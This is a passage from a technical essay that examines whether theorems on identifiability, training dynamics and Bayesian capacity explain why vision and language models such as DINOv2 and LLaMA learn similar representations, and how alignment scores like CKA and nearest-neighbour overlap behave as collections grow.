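where x₁ and x₂ come from the same scene. H is the entropy, which is largest when the vectors are spread evenly over the available space. That space is a cube with as many dimensions as there are content variables.

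At the optimum, the first term is zero and the vectors fill the cube evenly. Both are possible at once, because the encoders can extract the content and spread it out. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Hold the picture fixed and change m₂, the part specific to the text. The vector g₁(x₁) stays the same, and g₂(x₂) must equal it, so g₂ can't depend on m₂. In the same way, g₁ can't depend on m₁.
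2. Style can change between the two members of a pair, so neither encoder can depend on style.
3. Only content remains. Its image has to fill a cube of the same dimension evenly, so the encoders can't discard any of it.

This result is called block-identifiability because it recovers the content variables as a group without separating them. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) extends it to any number of modalities. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) recovers the block of variables that each subset of modalities shares, assuming that shared variables may influence the specific ones but not the reverse.

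If captions never mention colour, then colour is a variable specific to images, and by the same reasoning the optimal image encoder discards it. Both encoders would then agree perfectly and place the two cars at the same point, but only because the image encoder had discarded colour information that was in the images. This reasoning doesn't apply to an image encoder trained only on pictures, so it need not discard colour.

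Daunhawer and colleagues confirmed the theorem in simulations, where the learned vectors predicted content almost perfectly and modality-specific variables not at all. They then trained encoders on rendered scenes with written descriptions. The encoders captured the object's shape and position, which both modalities contained, and mostly discarded its rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which only the pictures showed. However, a classifier could still tell from the text vectors which of five types of phrase the description used, with 48% to 80% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to a violated assumption, since the theorem requires all hidden variables to be continuous and the type of phrase is discrete. This is a real limitation for text, because many of the choices writers make are discrete. The theorem also assumes that the number of content variables is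 known.

Still, the theorem roughly describes CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder on matching pairs with a loss of similar form. It doesn't describe DINOv2 and a LLaMA model, because nothing in their training corresponds to the term ‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖, which compares the two encoders' outputs for an image and a text from the same scene.

One could instead apply the 2021 theorem separately to an image encoder trained on altered pictures and a text encoder trained on altered texts, but each encoder would recover whatever its own alterations preserve. If the pictures are randomly recoloured, colour counts as style in the images, but the text encoder would still recover it because a paraphrase of "a red car" preserves the colour.

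Even with identical content, the two encoders would agree only up to an invertible map, and that map may be nonlinear. In two dimensions, for example, it could rotate each point around the centre of the square by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre. The points would still fill the square evenly, so the loss wouldn't change, but some neighbouring points would move apart. Joint training avoids this problem because the first term of the loss forces both encoders to rotate the points in the same way.

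### Shared variables without pairs

Some theorems don't require paired data. Sturma, Drton and colleagues prove one in *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (2023). Their motivation came from biology, where photographing a cell and sequencing its genes each destroy it, so no cell can provide both measurements. They also mention images and text as an application. In their model, each data source, or domain, mixes some shared hidden variables with some of its own, and only each domain's separate distribution is available.

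The recovery starts with independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, which finds the independent sources of variation in each domain. An algorithm then matches sources across domains by comparing the shapes of their distributions. Suppose rainfall and crowd size vary independently and affect the measurements in both domains. ICA returns two unlabelled sources per domain. If one source in each domain is near zero on most days and very large on a few, and the other isn't, the algorithm can match the sources without using measurements from both domains for the same day.

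Sturma and colleagues prove that this recovers the number of shared variables and the joint distribution of the domains, under demanding conditions:

- Every domain must be a linear mixture of its hidden variables, and the mixture must not lose any of them.
- The independent sources must all have different distributions, since otherwise the algorithm couldn't tell which ones to match. The researchers show that this is necessary in most cases.
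- No source may have a symmetric distribution, or the algorithm couldn't distinguish it from its own negative. This excludes the bell curve.

In such a world, separately trained models could agree on the sources their domains share without having the same information. ICA runs on each domain alone and recovers its sources up to order and sign. Changing the order or signs doesn't affect distances, so distances between matching items would be identical in the shared parts of the two representations. An item's nearest neighbours could still differ between the full representations, because each also contains sources specific to its domain.

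The linear condition makes this hard to apply to photographs, where one object can hide another in a way no linear mixture can reproduce. Without linearity, as von Kügelgen and colleagues recall, recovering independent variables from single observations is impossible in general, which is why researchers turned to pairs. *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures* (2024) also assumes linear mixtures. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) describes unpaired data as much harder to handle, and notes that earlier theorems required the numbers of content and style variables to be known in advance.

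These theorems show that unpaired data can contain enough information to find the shared variables. But they assume a much simpler world and apply to learning methods that neither DINOv2 nor LLaMA uses, so they don't explain why these two models learn similar representations.

### Datasets that sample the world differently

Image and text datasets would differ even if every scene were described perfectly. A camera records everything in front of it, including the road under the car, while a writer mentions only what seems worth mentioning. Photographs and text can therefore contain the same things in different combinations.

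In the PMI argument, differences in how often things appear cancel out, but differences in which things appear together change the distances. More text from the same writers would not remove this change. Balestriero and LeCun's bound for mismatched pairs allows for such differences only if they are small compared with the spectral gap.

There is some evidence that the statistics of images and text can match. Huh and colleagues calculated which colours occur together in the CIFAR-10 photographs, built a representation from the PMI values, and compared it with language models' representations of colour words. Both roughly resembled the way people perceive colours, with similar colours close together. This is encouraging because nobody designed the photographs and the text to match. But colours form a small and unusually regular set, and the result may not extend to which objects occur together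 in photographs and text.

Models in chemistry and materials science allow a broader comparison, because many groups have trained similar models on different datasets. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares 59 of them. Some work with the three-dimensional positions of atoms, others with protein sequences or strings of characters that encode a molecule's structure.

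Models of small molecules aligned across these formats, and the highest scores exceeded those between vision and language models. The strings don't specify the positions of the atoms, but the molecules in this test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so each string nearly determines the shape. Alignment between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was almost twice as strong as alignment between the small-molecule models. Both results fit the idea that alignment is higher when each format determines more of what the other contains.

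On materials similar to those in the training sets, the models that predicted energies best were the most alike, while weak models differed from each other. Models with different architectures trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. This may be partly due to the labels. The methods for calculating energies differ between some of these datasets, so changing the dataset can also change what the model has to predict.

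The researchers then tested the models on large molecules unlike most of their training data. Neighbour lists agreed less, but measures of overall similarity went up. Nearly all the models had collapsed onto similar representations that lacked important information about the molecules, and these representations grouped by architecture instead of by training data. Most of the models also predicted energies poorly for these molecules. High overall similarity can therefore mean that models are missing the same information, and comparing their representations without checking their predictions wouldn't reveal this.

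## What happens when objectives, model sizes and training runs differ?

Even if photographs and text carried the same information, DINOv2 and a LLaMA model could still learn different representations because of their different objectives, sizes or random starting weights. Huh and colleagues gave three informal arguments that scale overcomes such differences.

### Arguments from scale

Huh and colleagues propose in their multitask scaling hypothesis that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions. They treat every training example as a further constraint and describe next-token prediction and contrastive learning as combining many tasks.

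Adding tasks can only shrink the set of representations that solve all of them, since a representation that solves ten tasks also solves any five of them, but the remaining representations may still differ a lot. Adding a thousand labels to the classifier for cats, dogs and trucks would add a thousand tasks, yet every stretched version of its representation would still solve all of them. A theorem would therefore need tasks that rule out stretching. It would also need both models to solve the same tasks, but matching crops of a photograph is a different task from predicting a word.

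The capacity hypothesis assumes that an objective has one globally best representation. A small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. Two large networks are more likely to be able to compute it, and so to learn the same representation. For a single objective, a theorem would have to show that the best representation is unique and that training finds it. For different objectives, Huh and colleagues add the condition that they "share similar minimizers". An explanation of the similarity between vision and language models has to establish this condition. Extra capacity doesn't help with that, because it brings each network closer to the optimum of its own objective, and those optima may differ.

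Capacity also has a drawback, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues try to address this with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that deep networks tend to find simple solutions and that larger networks do so more strongly. This tendency comes partly from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and partly from the training procedure itself. To turn the hypothesis into a theorem, one would have to define simplicity in the same way for both models, show that only one solution (up to rotation) is simplest, and prove that training reaches it. Mathematicians have done most of this for networks made of linear layers.

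Huh and colleagues restrict all three arguments to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that only keeps a car in its lane may work best with shortcuts that no other system shares.

### Many objectives as forms of cross-entropy

Reizinger and colleagues argue that different objectives might still share an optimum because many of them are forms of cross-entropy, which rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The correct answer is a category for an image classifier, the next token for a language model, and the true partner among several candidates for InfoNCE. DIET, a method for learning from unlabelled images, treats every training image as its own category. In their view, this common form helps explain why models with different objectives learned similar representations.

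I think this explains less than it seems to. The true probabilities always minimise cross-entropy, but two losses with this same formula can have different optima because they train networks to predict different things. Given a photograph of a dog on a beach, a classifier estimates the probability of "dog", while an InfoNCE learner estimates which other crop came from the same photograph. A network could classify the photograph perfectly without storing anything about the beach, but that information would be very useful for matching the crops.

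Reizinger and colleagues make a similar point about how self-supervised methods alter images. They write that different sets of alterations may have different "Platonic ideals", because a learner provably recovers only what the alterations preserve.

They also list gaps in identifiability theory besides finite data and unfinished training. The theorems don't account for how the weights were initialised or predict how quickly a method converges. Except for DIET, identifiability proofs are also mostly missing for non-contrastive methods such as DINOv2, which keep vectors apart without comparing an image with negatives.

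Contrastive and non-contrastive methods often learn similar representations, and Reizinger and colleagues take this as a hint that some non-contrastive methods are identifiable too. The hint is a sensible guide for research, but it would be circular to infer identifiability from the similarity and then use it to explain the similarity.

### Two losses, one set of pairs

The effect of the objective is easiest to see when everything else is equal. Shi and colleagues prove a theorem about two contrastive learners trained on pairs with the same statistics, one with InfoNCE and the other with the spectral contrastive loss.

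Their idealised world has finitely many items. Each has a true vector of length one, K(x, x′) is the inner product of two of these vectors, and the squared distance between them is D = 2 − 2K. An item x′ appears as the partner of x with probability

P(x′) exp(K(x, x′)/t) / Z

so similar items are paired more often, and a smaller t makes this preference stronger. The theorem assumes that the normalising constant Z is the same for every x. The ratio of this probability to chance is then exp(K/t)/Z.

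With its temperature set to t, the InfoNCE learner fits the logarithm of the ratio, which is K/t minus a constant. With enough data, it recovers K and therefore the distances D. The spectral learner fits the ratio itself. After rescaling its vectors to length one, its kernel is

exp(K/t) / exp(1/t) = exp(−D/2t)

and its squared distances are 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)). For three values of D, this gives:

| InfoNCE learner | Spectral learner, t = 0.5 | Spectral learner, t = 0.1 |
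|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

The order of the distances never changes, so both learners find the same nearest neighbours, but the ratios between distances do change. At t = 0.5, a squared distance that was four times another becomes only 2.2 times as large, and at t = 0.1 the two are almost equal. Suppose two items are at a squared distance of 0.5 from each other and 2 from a third. The CKA between the two learners is then 0.99 for t = 0.5 and 0.86 for t = 0.1. More data would not raise the CKA, because each learner has already reached its own optimum.

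Shi and colleagues checked the theorem by computing both optima from simulated samples and comparing how they ordered all the distances among eight items. The two learners agreed completely in none of 96 pairs of runs with up to 268 million training examples, and in 94 with 17 billion. Such a strict test needs a lot of data, partly because distant items rarely appear together. At t = 0.1, two items at a squared distance of 2 appear together, relative to chance, about 22,000 times less often than an item appears with itself.

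The prediction failed on trained networks. The researchers trained networks with each of the two losses on 500,000 images from CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial images resembling the CIFAR-10 photographs. If the theorem described these networks, some increasing function of one network's distances would reproduce the other's. But in all 64 pairs, even the nearest neighbours differed between the two networks. After a straight-line fit, the best increasing function removed only 15% of the remaining difference in the median pair, compared with all of it in the idealised model. A similar correction explained almost none of the difference between pretrained vision and language models.

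The theorem therefore shows how two objectives could produce the same neighbours with different distances, but trained networks also differ for other reasons. They do not meet several of the theorem's premises, including the premise that a learner can choose any kernel, because a network can compute only some kernels.

### Similarity among 64 vision models

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) examines the effect of the objective in 64 existing vision models. It calculates the CKA between every pair of models on each of 23 image collections, then tests whether the pairs that are most alike on one collection, such as photographs of flowers, are also most alike on another, such as medical images.

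Similarities between models were generally consistent across image collections, with an average correlation of 0.756 between two collections. The training objective affected this consistency most, while architecture and model size mattered less. Similarities between self-supervised models carried over best from one collection to another, and similarities between image classifiers and image–text models carried over worst. The image–text models were the most similar to each other, while the self-supervised models were less alike but kept the same pattern of similarities across collections.

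When Ciernik and colleagues mapped the models by these similarities, most of the image–text and self-supervised models formed separate clusters. Models did not visibly cluster by size or architecture. If all these objectives had the same optimum and the models were close to it, we wouldn't expect these clusters. But the training data also differed between objectives. Only image–text models were trained on the largest datasets, for example, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, were classifiers. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data.

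The results of Ciernik and colleagues also complicate the claim that good models converge. On collections with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, two models that both classified the images well always had similar representations. On ImageNet, which has many kinds of subject, many accurate models had dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied images offer more context, so several strategies can succeed. This counts against at least the simplest form of the multitask argument, under which a collection with more kinds of subject should leave models less freedom.

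### Two runs of a linear autoencoder

Two networks with the same data, objective and architecture can still differ because they start from different random weights. Shi and colleagues analysed this for a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input x by a matrix E to get a representation and by a second matrix W to reconstruct the input. As with the classifiers, W can undo any stretch by E, so the reconstruction loss doesn't determine the distances between representations.

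The mechanism is visible in a network with a single number e as its encoder and a single number w as its decoder. The loss L depends only on the product we, and reconstruction is perfect when we = 1. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the two weights change at the rates

de/dt = −w L′(we) and dw/dt = −e L′(we)

It follows that e(de/dt) = w(dw/dt), so e² − w² stays constant throughout training. Call this constant λ, the initial imbalance. At the optimum w = 1/e, so e² − 1/e² = λ, and solving for e² gives

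e² = (λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

An imbalance of 1.5 gives e² = 2, and an imbalance of −1.5 gives e² = 0.5. The data affect L′, but L′ no longer appears in the result.

With two entries, each direction can have its own imbalance. Suppose that without any stretching, one photograph is at a squared distance of 1 from a second photograph along the first direction, and 1.44 from a third along the second direction. Two runs with opposite imbalances would place them as follows:

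| Initial imbalances | Squared distance to the second photograph | Squared distance to the third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 2 | 0.72 |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.88 |

Both runs reconstruct the photographs equally well, but the first photograph has a different nearest neighbour in each.

Shi and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for matrices, where the imbalances are the eigenvalues of EEᵀ − WᵀW at the start of training. Two runs that start from independent random weights have a CKA below 1 with probability one. The chance that it comes close to 1 has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Both runs keep the same directions of the data, so they store the same information at different scales.

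Weight decay removes the freedom because, among all solutions with we = 1, the sum e² + w² is smallest when e² = w² = 1, whatever the initial weights were. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder also removes it. Starting from very small weights nearly removes it, because the imbalance is then close to zero.

Simulations were consistent with this. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the criteria for matching distances, CKA or neighbours at any finite sample size, and neither did any of 500 pairs trained as if on unlimited data. With weight decay, shared weights or small initial weights, the runs matched reliably when there were at least 4,096 training examples.

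### Where trained networks disagreed with the prediction

Shi and colleagues then used CIFAR-5m to train image networks that ended in two linear layers, and compared the nine numbers passed between these layers. They had recorded their predictions in advance. As predicted, weight decay made the distances match in all 96 pairs of runs on 250,000 images.

Several other predictions failed:

- Without weight decay, the researchers expected unreliable agreement on neighbours. At 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed within the tolerance they had set.
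- They expected small initial weights to work nearly as well as weight decay when training used momentum, a common method that carries over part of each previous step. The agreement was clearly worse.
- They expected reliable agreement on distances when the last two layers followed gradient flow from small or balanced weights. This happened in only one of four cases.

A good explanation for the result with momentum is that momentum doesn't keep the imbalance constant, and it created a larger one than gradient flow did in all eight comparisons. In the gradient-flow runs, much of the disagreement remained even after correction for the imbalance, so that part must come from elsewhere in the network.

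The most interesting failure is the unexpected agreement on neighbours, which far exceeded what the theory guarantees. A result in the same paper shows that an item keeps its neighbours if the next item out is so much farther away that the stretching can't bring it closer than they are. For ten neighbours, this guarantee covered at most 4.7% of the images.

Weight decay may also help explain why two runs of the same recipe often differ by little more than a rotation, as *Measured or Real?* found in its CIFAR-10 experiment. It favours one particular stretch of a representation by balancing the representation against the weights that turn it into the output. Vision and language models have different outputs, so this balancing gives no reason to expect distances in their representations to match.

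### Gradient noise as a tie-breaker

Ziyin and Chuang found a different tie-breaker, one that can make networks agree even when they receive different inputs. The theorem first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). It concerns stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few training examples at a time. Because these examples vary, each step is noisy. To a first approximation, training with a small step size η minimises

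E[ℓ] + η E‖∇ℓ‖²

where ℓ is the loss on one example and ∇ℓ is its gradient. When many solutions have the same average loss, the second term favours those where the gradients of single examples are small.

Ziyin and Chuang study networks made of trainable linear layers between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks, A and B, may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. They receive the same underlying data x in different forms, Z_A x and Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are any invertible matrices. Both predict the same labels, which are a linear function of x plus random noise. Ziyin and Chuang prove that at every global minimum of the combined loss (as η approaches zero), every hidden layer of A matches every hidden layer of B up to a rotation and a uniform rescaling.

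A small example shows how the inputs can differ without affecting the result. Let x consist of two independent features x₁ and x₂ with variance 1, and let the labels be these two features plus noise of variance s in each. Network A receives (x₁, x₂), and network B receives (4x₁, x₂). Each has two layers. If the hidden layer computes (r₁x₁, r₂x₂), the second layer must multiply by 1/r₁ and 1/r₂ to give the right answer. Up to a constant factor, the gradient term is then

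2s (r₁² + r₂²) + s (1/r₁² + 1/r₂²) · E‖input‖²

The first part comes from the second layer's weights, whose gradients grow with the hidden vector. The second part comes from the first layer's weights, whose gradients grow with the second layer's weights. Making either r very large or very small increases one of these parts. Since r₁ and r₂ appear in the same way, the minimum has r₁ = r₂ in both networks. B's stretched input affects only the total E‖input‖², which changes r₁ and r₂ by the same factor, so the hidden layers of A and B have a CKA of 1.

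Weight decay would instead minimise the sum of the squared weights. The first layer of B needs a weight of only r₁/4 for the stretched feature, so the minimum is at r₁² = 4 and r₂² = 1, while for A both are 1. The CKA between the hidden layers is then 0.86. Weight decay breaks the agreement in Ziyin and Chuang's setting because it makes the hidden layers depend on the scales of the inputs, which differ between the two networks. Shi and colleagues' two autoencoders received inputs on the same scale, so weight decay led both to the same solution.

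Gradient flow also breaks the agreement, because it has no noise and preserves the initial imbalance. The agreement therefore comes entirely from the gradient term.

### What the linear theorem covers

This theorem could apply to a vision model and a language model, with Z_A x as the image and Z_B x as the caption, only if both models learned the same labels. Ziyin and Chuang show that if the labels of one network are transformed, even by an invertible matrix, the hidden layers generally stop matching. LLaMA and DINOv2 have no labels in common, so the theorem doesn't explain their similarity.

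The representations also differ if one network's input has a feature that the other's lacks and the labels depend on that feature. In addition, the theorem requires the errors at the optimum to be noise that is independent of the input. It fails for a linear network when the labels are a general nonlinear function of the input, because the network's errors then depend on the input.

The proof describes the minima of an approximate loss, but Ziyin and Chuang do not prove that training converges to them. Sometimes it can't, because when the two features have very different scales, the matching solution may lie in a valley so steep that steps of ordinary size overshoot it. Ziyin and Chuang report that their experiments with deep linear networks did produce matching representations.

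The theorem predicts that every layer matches every other layer, even within one network, because the intermediate layers only rotate their inputs. But in the small transformers that Doshi and colleagues studied, similarity peaked in the middle layers.

Ziyin and Chuang say that their mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. All the solutions compute the same function, so they are equally simple and need the same capacity. Whether they are equally simple, however, depends on what simplicity means. Huh and colleagues include preferences that arise from training, and a preference for small gradients could count as one. On that reading, the theorem is the most complete version of the simplicity argument so far. It defines the preference exactly and shows that it leaves one solution up to rotation and rescaling, though only for linear networks with the same labels.

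### Models of unequal size

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to make the capacity argument precise. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each setting of the model's parameters, and updates it with every training example to get a posterior.

As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the settings that best approximate the true distribution. Suppose setting θ has a KL divergence from the truth that is δ larger than that of the best setting. After n examples, the odds of θ against the best setting have typically fallen by a factor of

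exp(−nδ)

For δ = 0.01, the factor is about 1 in 22,000 after 1,000 examples, and far smaller after 10,000. Two models that are flexible enough to represent the true distribution will both end up representing it. The paper concludes that they learn the same function and therefore have aligned representations.

The first half of this conclusion is standard, but the second doesn't follow without further assumptions. Data can only distinguish between settings that make different predictions. In the one-number autoencoder, every choice of e with w = 1/e makes the same predictions, so δ is zero between any two of them and the factor stays at 1 however much data there is. The posterior narrows towards the curve ew = 1, but its spread along that curve depends only on the prior. This is the Bayesian counterpart of Shi and colleagues' result that more data doesn't remove the stretch.

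Two learners also need to approximate the same distribution, and the paper assumes that the networks have similar training data. Images and text have different distributions, so each posterior can concentrate perfectly without the two posteriors having anything in common. Ruling this out requires a further argument that connects the distributions, as the PMI argument tries to do.

The paper also proves a "disunion theorem", by which models with different powers of approximation learn distinct representations, and the separation grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. The formula above suggests why the growth would be exponential. If a small model's best setting is 0.01 further from the truth than a large model's, the odds against the small model double about every 70 examples.

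Whitened JEPAs of different sizes can learn different representations even when they have the same data and loss. In the three-scene world, the best encoder with one entry merges the two cars, while the best encoder with two entries places all three scenes equally far apart. The CKA between these two encoders is only 0.71.

The separation theorem rules out exact agreement between models of unequal power, but such models can still become very similar, so the theorem doesn't contradict the capacity hypothesis. Suppose that one model's error falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as it grows, and another's from 0.05 to 0.005. Their predictions become more alike because both are approaching the truth, even though a statistician with enough data could still tell them apart with near certainty.

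Shi and colleagues prove a related limit for their contrastive learners. A model that can't represent the true kernel exactly will always differ from a richer model by at least some minimum amount, however much data both receive. They haven't tested this on trained networks, and the available measurements are mixed. Ciernik and colleagues cite earlier findings, including some by Kornblith and colleagues, that two networks trained from different random weights are more alike when both are wider. In their own comparison, similarities between models of the same size class were more consistent across image datasets than similarities between small and very large models.

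## Does the measured alignment match what the theorems predict?

The theorems that cover both images and text predict perfect alignment. Under Balestriero and LeCun's premises, an image encoder and a text encoder differ only by a rotation, while the PMI argument also allows a shift. In both cases, the embeddings of any two images are exactly as far apart as the embeddings of their captions. Once any shift is removed, CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score should therefore both be 1, regardless of the number of neighbours or the size of the collection.

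Real models fall far short of this. On Wikipedia captions, cross-modal scores have mostly stayed below 0.2. Herbst and colleagues measured more than 0.3 on two collections with cleaner captions, COCO and DOCCI, by pairing DINO vision models with language models adapted to produce text embeddings. At least one premise must therefore fail for these pairs, which is unsurprising because the premises include unlimited data and lossless captions. The measurements are more useful for finding out which premises fail and by how much.

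### What each score can confirm

Shi and colleagues order the ways in which two models can agree. These are the main ones, from strongest to weakest:

| The models agree on | Score that is 1 exactly in this case |
|---|---|
| All distances | – |
| All distances, up to one common factor | CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | Rank correlation between the two lists of distances |
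| Each item's ranking of all the others by distance | – |
| Each item's k nearest neighbours | Mutual nearest-neighbour score |

If two models agree exactly on one line, they also agree exactly on every line below it, but not necessarily on the lines above. Suppose one model places three photographs at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another places them at 1, 2 and 30. The fourth photograph has the same nearest neighbours in both models, but one of the distances is ten times larger in the second. The theorems predict agreement on the top line, while the main evidence for convergence comes from the bottom line. So a perfect neighbour score would not confirm the theorems' prediction, though an imperfect one would rule out exactly equal distances.

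Partial scores don't follow this order. Imagine 1,000 items spaced evenly along a line of length 1, and a second model that moves each item by a random amount, typically 0.001. The CKA between the two models is above 0.9999. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie within 0.005 of it, and about nine of the ten stay the same. With a million items on the line, the ten nearest neighbours lie within 0.000005, and the same random movements reduce the fraction of neighbours that stay the same to about 0.003. So two models can agree almost perfectly on distances and still share hardly any neighbours in a dense collection.

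The neighbour score also doesn't measure how well two encoders match images to captions. CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP 2, were trained to do this matching, but Herbst and colleagues found that on COCO and DOCCI, each model's image and text encoders shared fewer neighbours than the best separately trained pairs did. This can happen because the training losses compare images with captions, which only partly constrains the distances between images.

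### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues measured the neighbour score in larger collections. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items of the original experiment as queries and searched for their neighbours among increasing numbers of other items, up to 15 million image–text pairs from the web. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

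The small collection makes agreement easier because it offers few alternatives. If it contains only one other photograph of a car, that photograph will probably be the nearest neighbour of a car in both models. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption naming the same make of car, and both are sensible matches. Koepke and colleagues examined examples of the matches that survived in the larger collections and found that most were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

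When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the items as the collection grew, the score stayed stable. In the largest collection, this meant comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not fine structure. They add that the original test, which used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, also covered about 1% of the collection and so measured only coarse agreement.

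Shi and colleagues reply that the score falls at least partly because the scale changes. With a fixed k, the boundary around an item's neighbours moves inwards as the collection grows, so the score compares ever shorter distances. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected number of lost neighbours is approximately the number of items that the second model moves across this boundary. The effect can be strong even when the two arrangements are almost identical, as they are for the million items on a line. As with the real models, the score recovers if k grows in proportion, returning to about 0.89 with 10,000 neighbours among the million items.

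This explains the mechanism, but it doesn't rescue the prediction. If all distances were equal, the score would be 1 at every scale. And the change of scale affects some pairs of models much more than others. Shi and colleagues measured this on COCO, with between 256 and 16,384 images and k fixed at 10. They fitted a slope to each pair's scores, which gives the typical change each time the collection doubles:

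| Pair | Median slope | Score after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models with different random starts | −0.01 | 99% of the previous score |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 86% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 67% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 50% |

The median score of the vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Koepke and colleagues found the same contrast in their larger collections, where pairs of vision models such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder still scored 0.35 to 0.62.

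Shi and colleagues offer a conjecture about why these cases differ. If one representation is a smooth distortion of the other, items that are very close in one remain close in the other, and the score should level off above zero. It should fall towards zero only if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. Captions could easily cause this, because two almost identical photographs may have differently worded captions, and one caption may fit many different photographs. I therefore think the collapse is mainly evidence against one-to-one observation, which both cross-modal theorems assume. Two vision models don't have this problem, because they receive the same photographs.

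Koepke and colleagues also broke the one-to-one pairing, using a dataset with 11 machine-written captions for each photograph and another with 12 generated images for each text. Adding captions or images lowered the score, even when they counted any caption or image of the right item as a match. The score fell because an image's nearest neighbours may now be other images of the same text, while the text side has only one copy of that text. They treat this as a limitation of the score, and the drop is weak evidence about the models. When they adjusted the number of neighbours to the local density of items and merged the duplicates, the score remained stable. Averaging several captions into one vector, which raised alignment in Kutlu's experiments, avoids this problem because each image still has a single partner.

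### Stronger language models

The argument from population optima predicts both the level of alignment and how it changes as models improve. If larger and better-trained models come closer to a shared optimum, they should also come closer to each other. The original experiment found this trend, and Koepke and colleagues checked whether it continued in 55 language models, many of them newer.

Whether the old trend continues in newer models depends on how one measures a language model's strength. It partly continued on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and on plain text prediction, but not on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the original models' results and used it to predict the newer models' alignment. On all four tests, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average alignment each time. The newer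 models had better test results, but their alignment with DINOv2 had levelled off. This was also true of models trained only to predict text, and for all four sizes of DINOv2.

The size of the collection also matters. Among a million Wikipedia items, stronger language models no longer had higher alignment scores when the score used ten neighbours, but they did when it used 1% of the items as neighbours. So the models have become more alike mainly in their coarse structure.

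Herbst and colleagues think that poor captions hide part of the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 and found a correlation of 0.46 between alignment and general knowledge on the Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 on the detailed captions of DOCCI. For science questions, the correlation on DOCCI was 0.73. For school mathematics, they found no significant correlation. This is plausible, since knowing what things look like has little to do with arithmetic. It also limits what the trend can show, because a model may become much better at mathematics, and more capable on any broad measure, without becoming more aligned with the vision models.

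### Comparing with random pairings

Unrelated models can have high similarity scores, and the size of this effect varies between models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Wider models, whose vectors have more entries, get a higher CKA by chance. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs also tends to be higher by chance. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so scores could rise with model size even if the representations were not converging.

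Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the effect of width. If one shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, the average CKA for n items is

√(d_A d_B) / (n − 1)

where d_A and d_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations. The effective dimension counts how many directions the vectors really use, and is lower if a few directions dominate. With 1,024 items and an effective dimension of 100 in both models, the chance level is 0.098. If the language model's effective dimension doubles, it rises to 0.138. The chance level of the neighbour score stays at about 0.01, whatever the width.

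Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes by calibration. They shuffle the captions many times, and each time they repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the results exceed. An observed score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect score remains 1.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mostly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation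 Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

If this is right, it counts against the cross-modal theorems as an explanation. Those theorems allow the representations to differ only by a rotation, so the Procrustes distance would be zero if they applied. Given the weakened trend, there is little sign that the distance approaches zero as models get larger.

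But calibration can also distort a trend. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold τ follows the highest chance level among all pairs of layers, and the pair with that level may not be the pair that matches best. For example, if a small model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has 0.45 and 0.25, their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the small model now scores higher. One very high-dimensional layer may have lowered the large model's score by raising its threshold, even if that layer isn't in the best-matching pair.

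They then calculated, for each of four families of language models, the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

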